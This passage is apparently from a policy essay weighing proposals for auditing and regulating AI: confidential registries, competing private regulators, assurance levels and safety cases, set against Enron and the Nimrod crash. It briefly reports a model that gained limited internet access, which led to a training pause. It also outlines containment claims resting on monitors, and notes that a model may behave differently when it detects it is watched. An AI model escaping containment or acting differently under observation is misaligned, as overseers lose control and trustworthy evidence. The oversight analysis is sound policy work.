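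The auditor then designs new controls for the insurer and checks in later audits whether they work. This is a mistake because she is checking her own work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting for the energy company Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded by forbidding auditors to design their clients' financial systems and by creating a board to inspect audit firms. Farley and Lansang draw on financial auditing and should borrow this rule, though they shouldn't expect it to make audits perfect. In 2023, two decades after the board was created, its inspectors found serious deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they examined, though they tend to pick the riskier ones.

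A confidential intermediary would address a different problem. The evidence an auditor needs often belongs to several parties who won't share it. In New York, the vendor has the model, the employer has the hiring records, and the applicants know their own race and sex. A trusted body could receive all three, calculate the ratios, and publish only those. Hadfield proposes a similar arrangement for the most advanced models, a national registry where developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, its training data, the tests they had run, and what they knew of its dangers. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, so the government could quickly cut off most of a dangerous model's customers by suspending its registration. The registry would end null compliance for large models, since an unregistered one would be plainly illegal, but it wouldn't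 establish whether developers' disclosures were true.

Hadfield's more radical idea, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a market in regulation. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum level of bias in hiring tools. Licensed private regulators would work out technical rules for reaching them and compete for AI companies as clients. Every company would have to sign up with one, and a regulator whose clients missed the targets would lose its licence. She hopes competition would attract the money and talent that public agencies lack.

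The obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top grades to many that soon became almost worthless. Hadfield answers that a private regulator's business would vanish if the government caught it, and that its rivals would have every reason to report it. Whether this is enough depends on the chance of getting caught. If leniency earns a regulator an extra *g* a year, its licence is worth *V*, and the government detects leniency with probability *d* each year, then it pays to be strict only if

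*d* × *V* > *g*

*d* has to exceed 5 percent if the licence is worth €200 million and the gain is €10 million. That should be easy for hiring tools, because officials can rerun the bias tests every year. For biological weapons, Hadfield suggests requiring that a model add nothing to the risk from existing tools. If officials could discover a failure only after an attack, *d* might be far below 5 percent, and they would have to judge the private regulator's tests directly. Her market therefore suits the bank's model better than the laboratory's, although she designed it with the most advanced AI in mind.

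She also explains why auditors need more than queries. An auditor who only queries a chatbot has trouble telling what the model does from what its filters do, and can't see how often users talk to it about suicide or whether the company has since changed the model. These are good reasons for deeper access, but operating logs, version records and an unfiltered copy of the model would be enough, and the auditor would not have to interpret the model's weights.

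Because "audited" can mean almost anything, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. The lowest is a limited check of particular systems over a fixed period, in which the auditor takes a good deal on trust. At the highest, auditors verify continuously and use methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Such labels would have helped in New York, where readers could not easily tell whether an audit used data on real applicants or random numbers. They would also stop a developer from presenting a week of queries as a full inspection. The levels describe how thoroughly the auditor looked, but they don't show how reliable her tools for reading a model's internals are.

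The last proposal, the safety case, puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release. It had recently paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited access to the internet. In a safety case for keeping such a model contained, the developer might claim that the model has no route to the internet, that a monitor would detect an attempt to find one, and that staff could stop the attempt in time. A critic can challenge each claim separately, which is hard to do with a collection of test results. So far, though, the company both writes the argument and decides whether to accept it.

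British industry has used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft, with the support of an independent adviser, QinetiQ. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open, and almost everyone involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because of its long record.

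Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The danger lay in the aircraft's design, and someone who examined that compartment carefully could have found it, but someone who read only the safety case would have concluded that all was well. Looking inside would have helped here, unlike in New York. An auditor who reviews an AI laboratory's safety case should therefore be free to test its claims on the model. If the safety case claims that the model behaved well without detecting that it was being watched, the auditor will also want to examine the model's activations.
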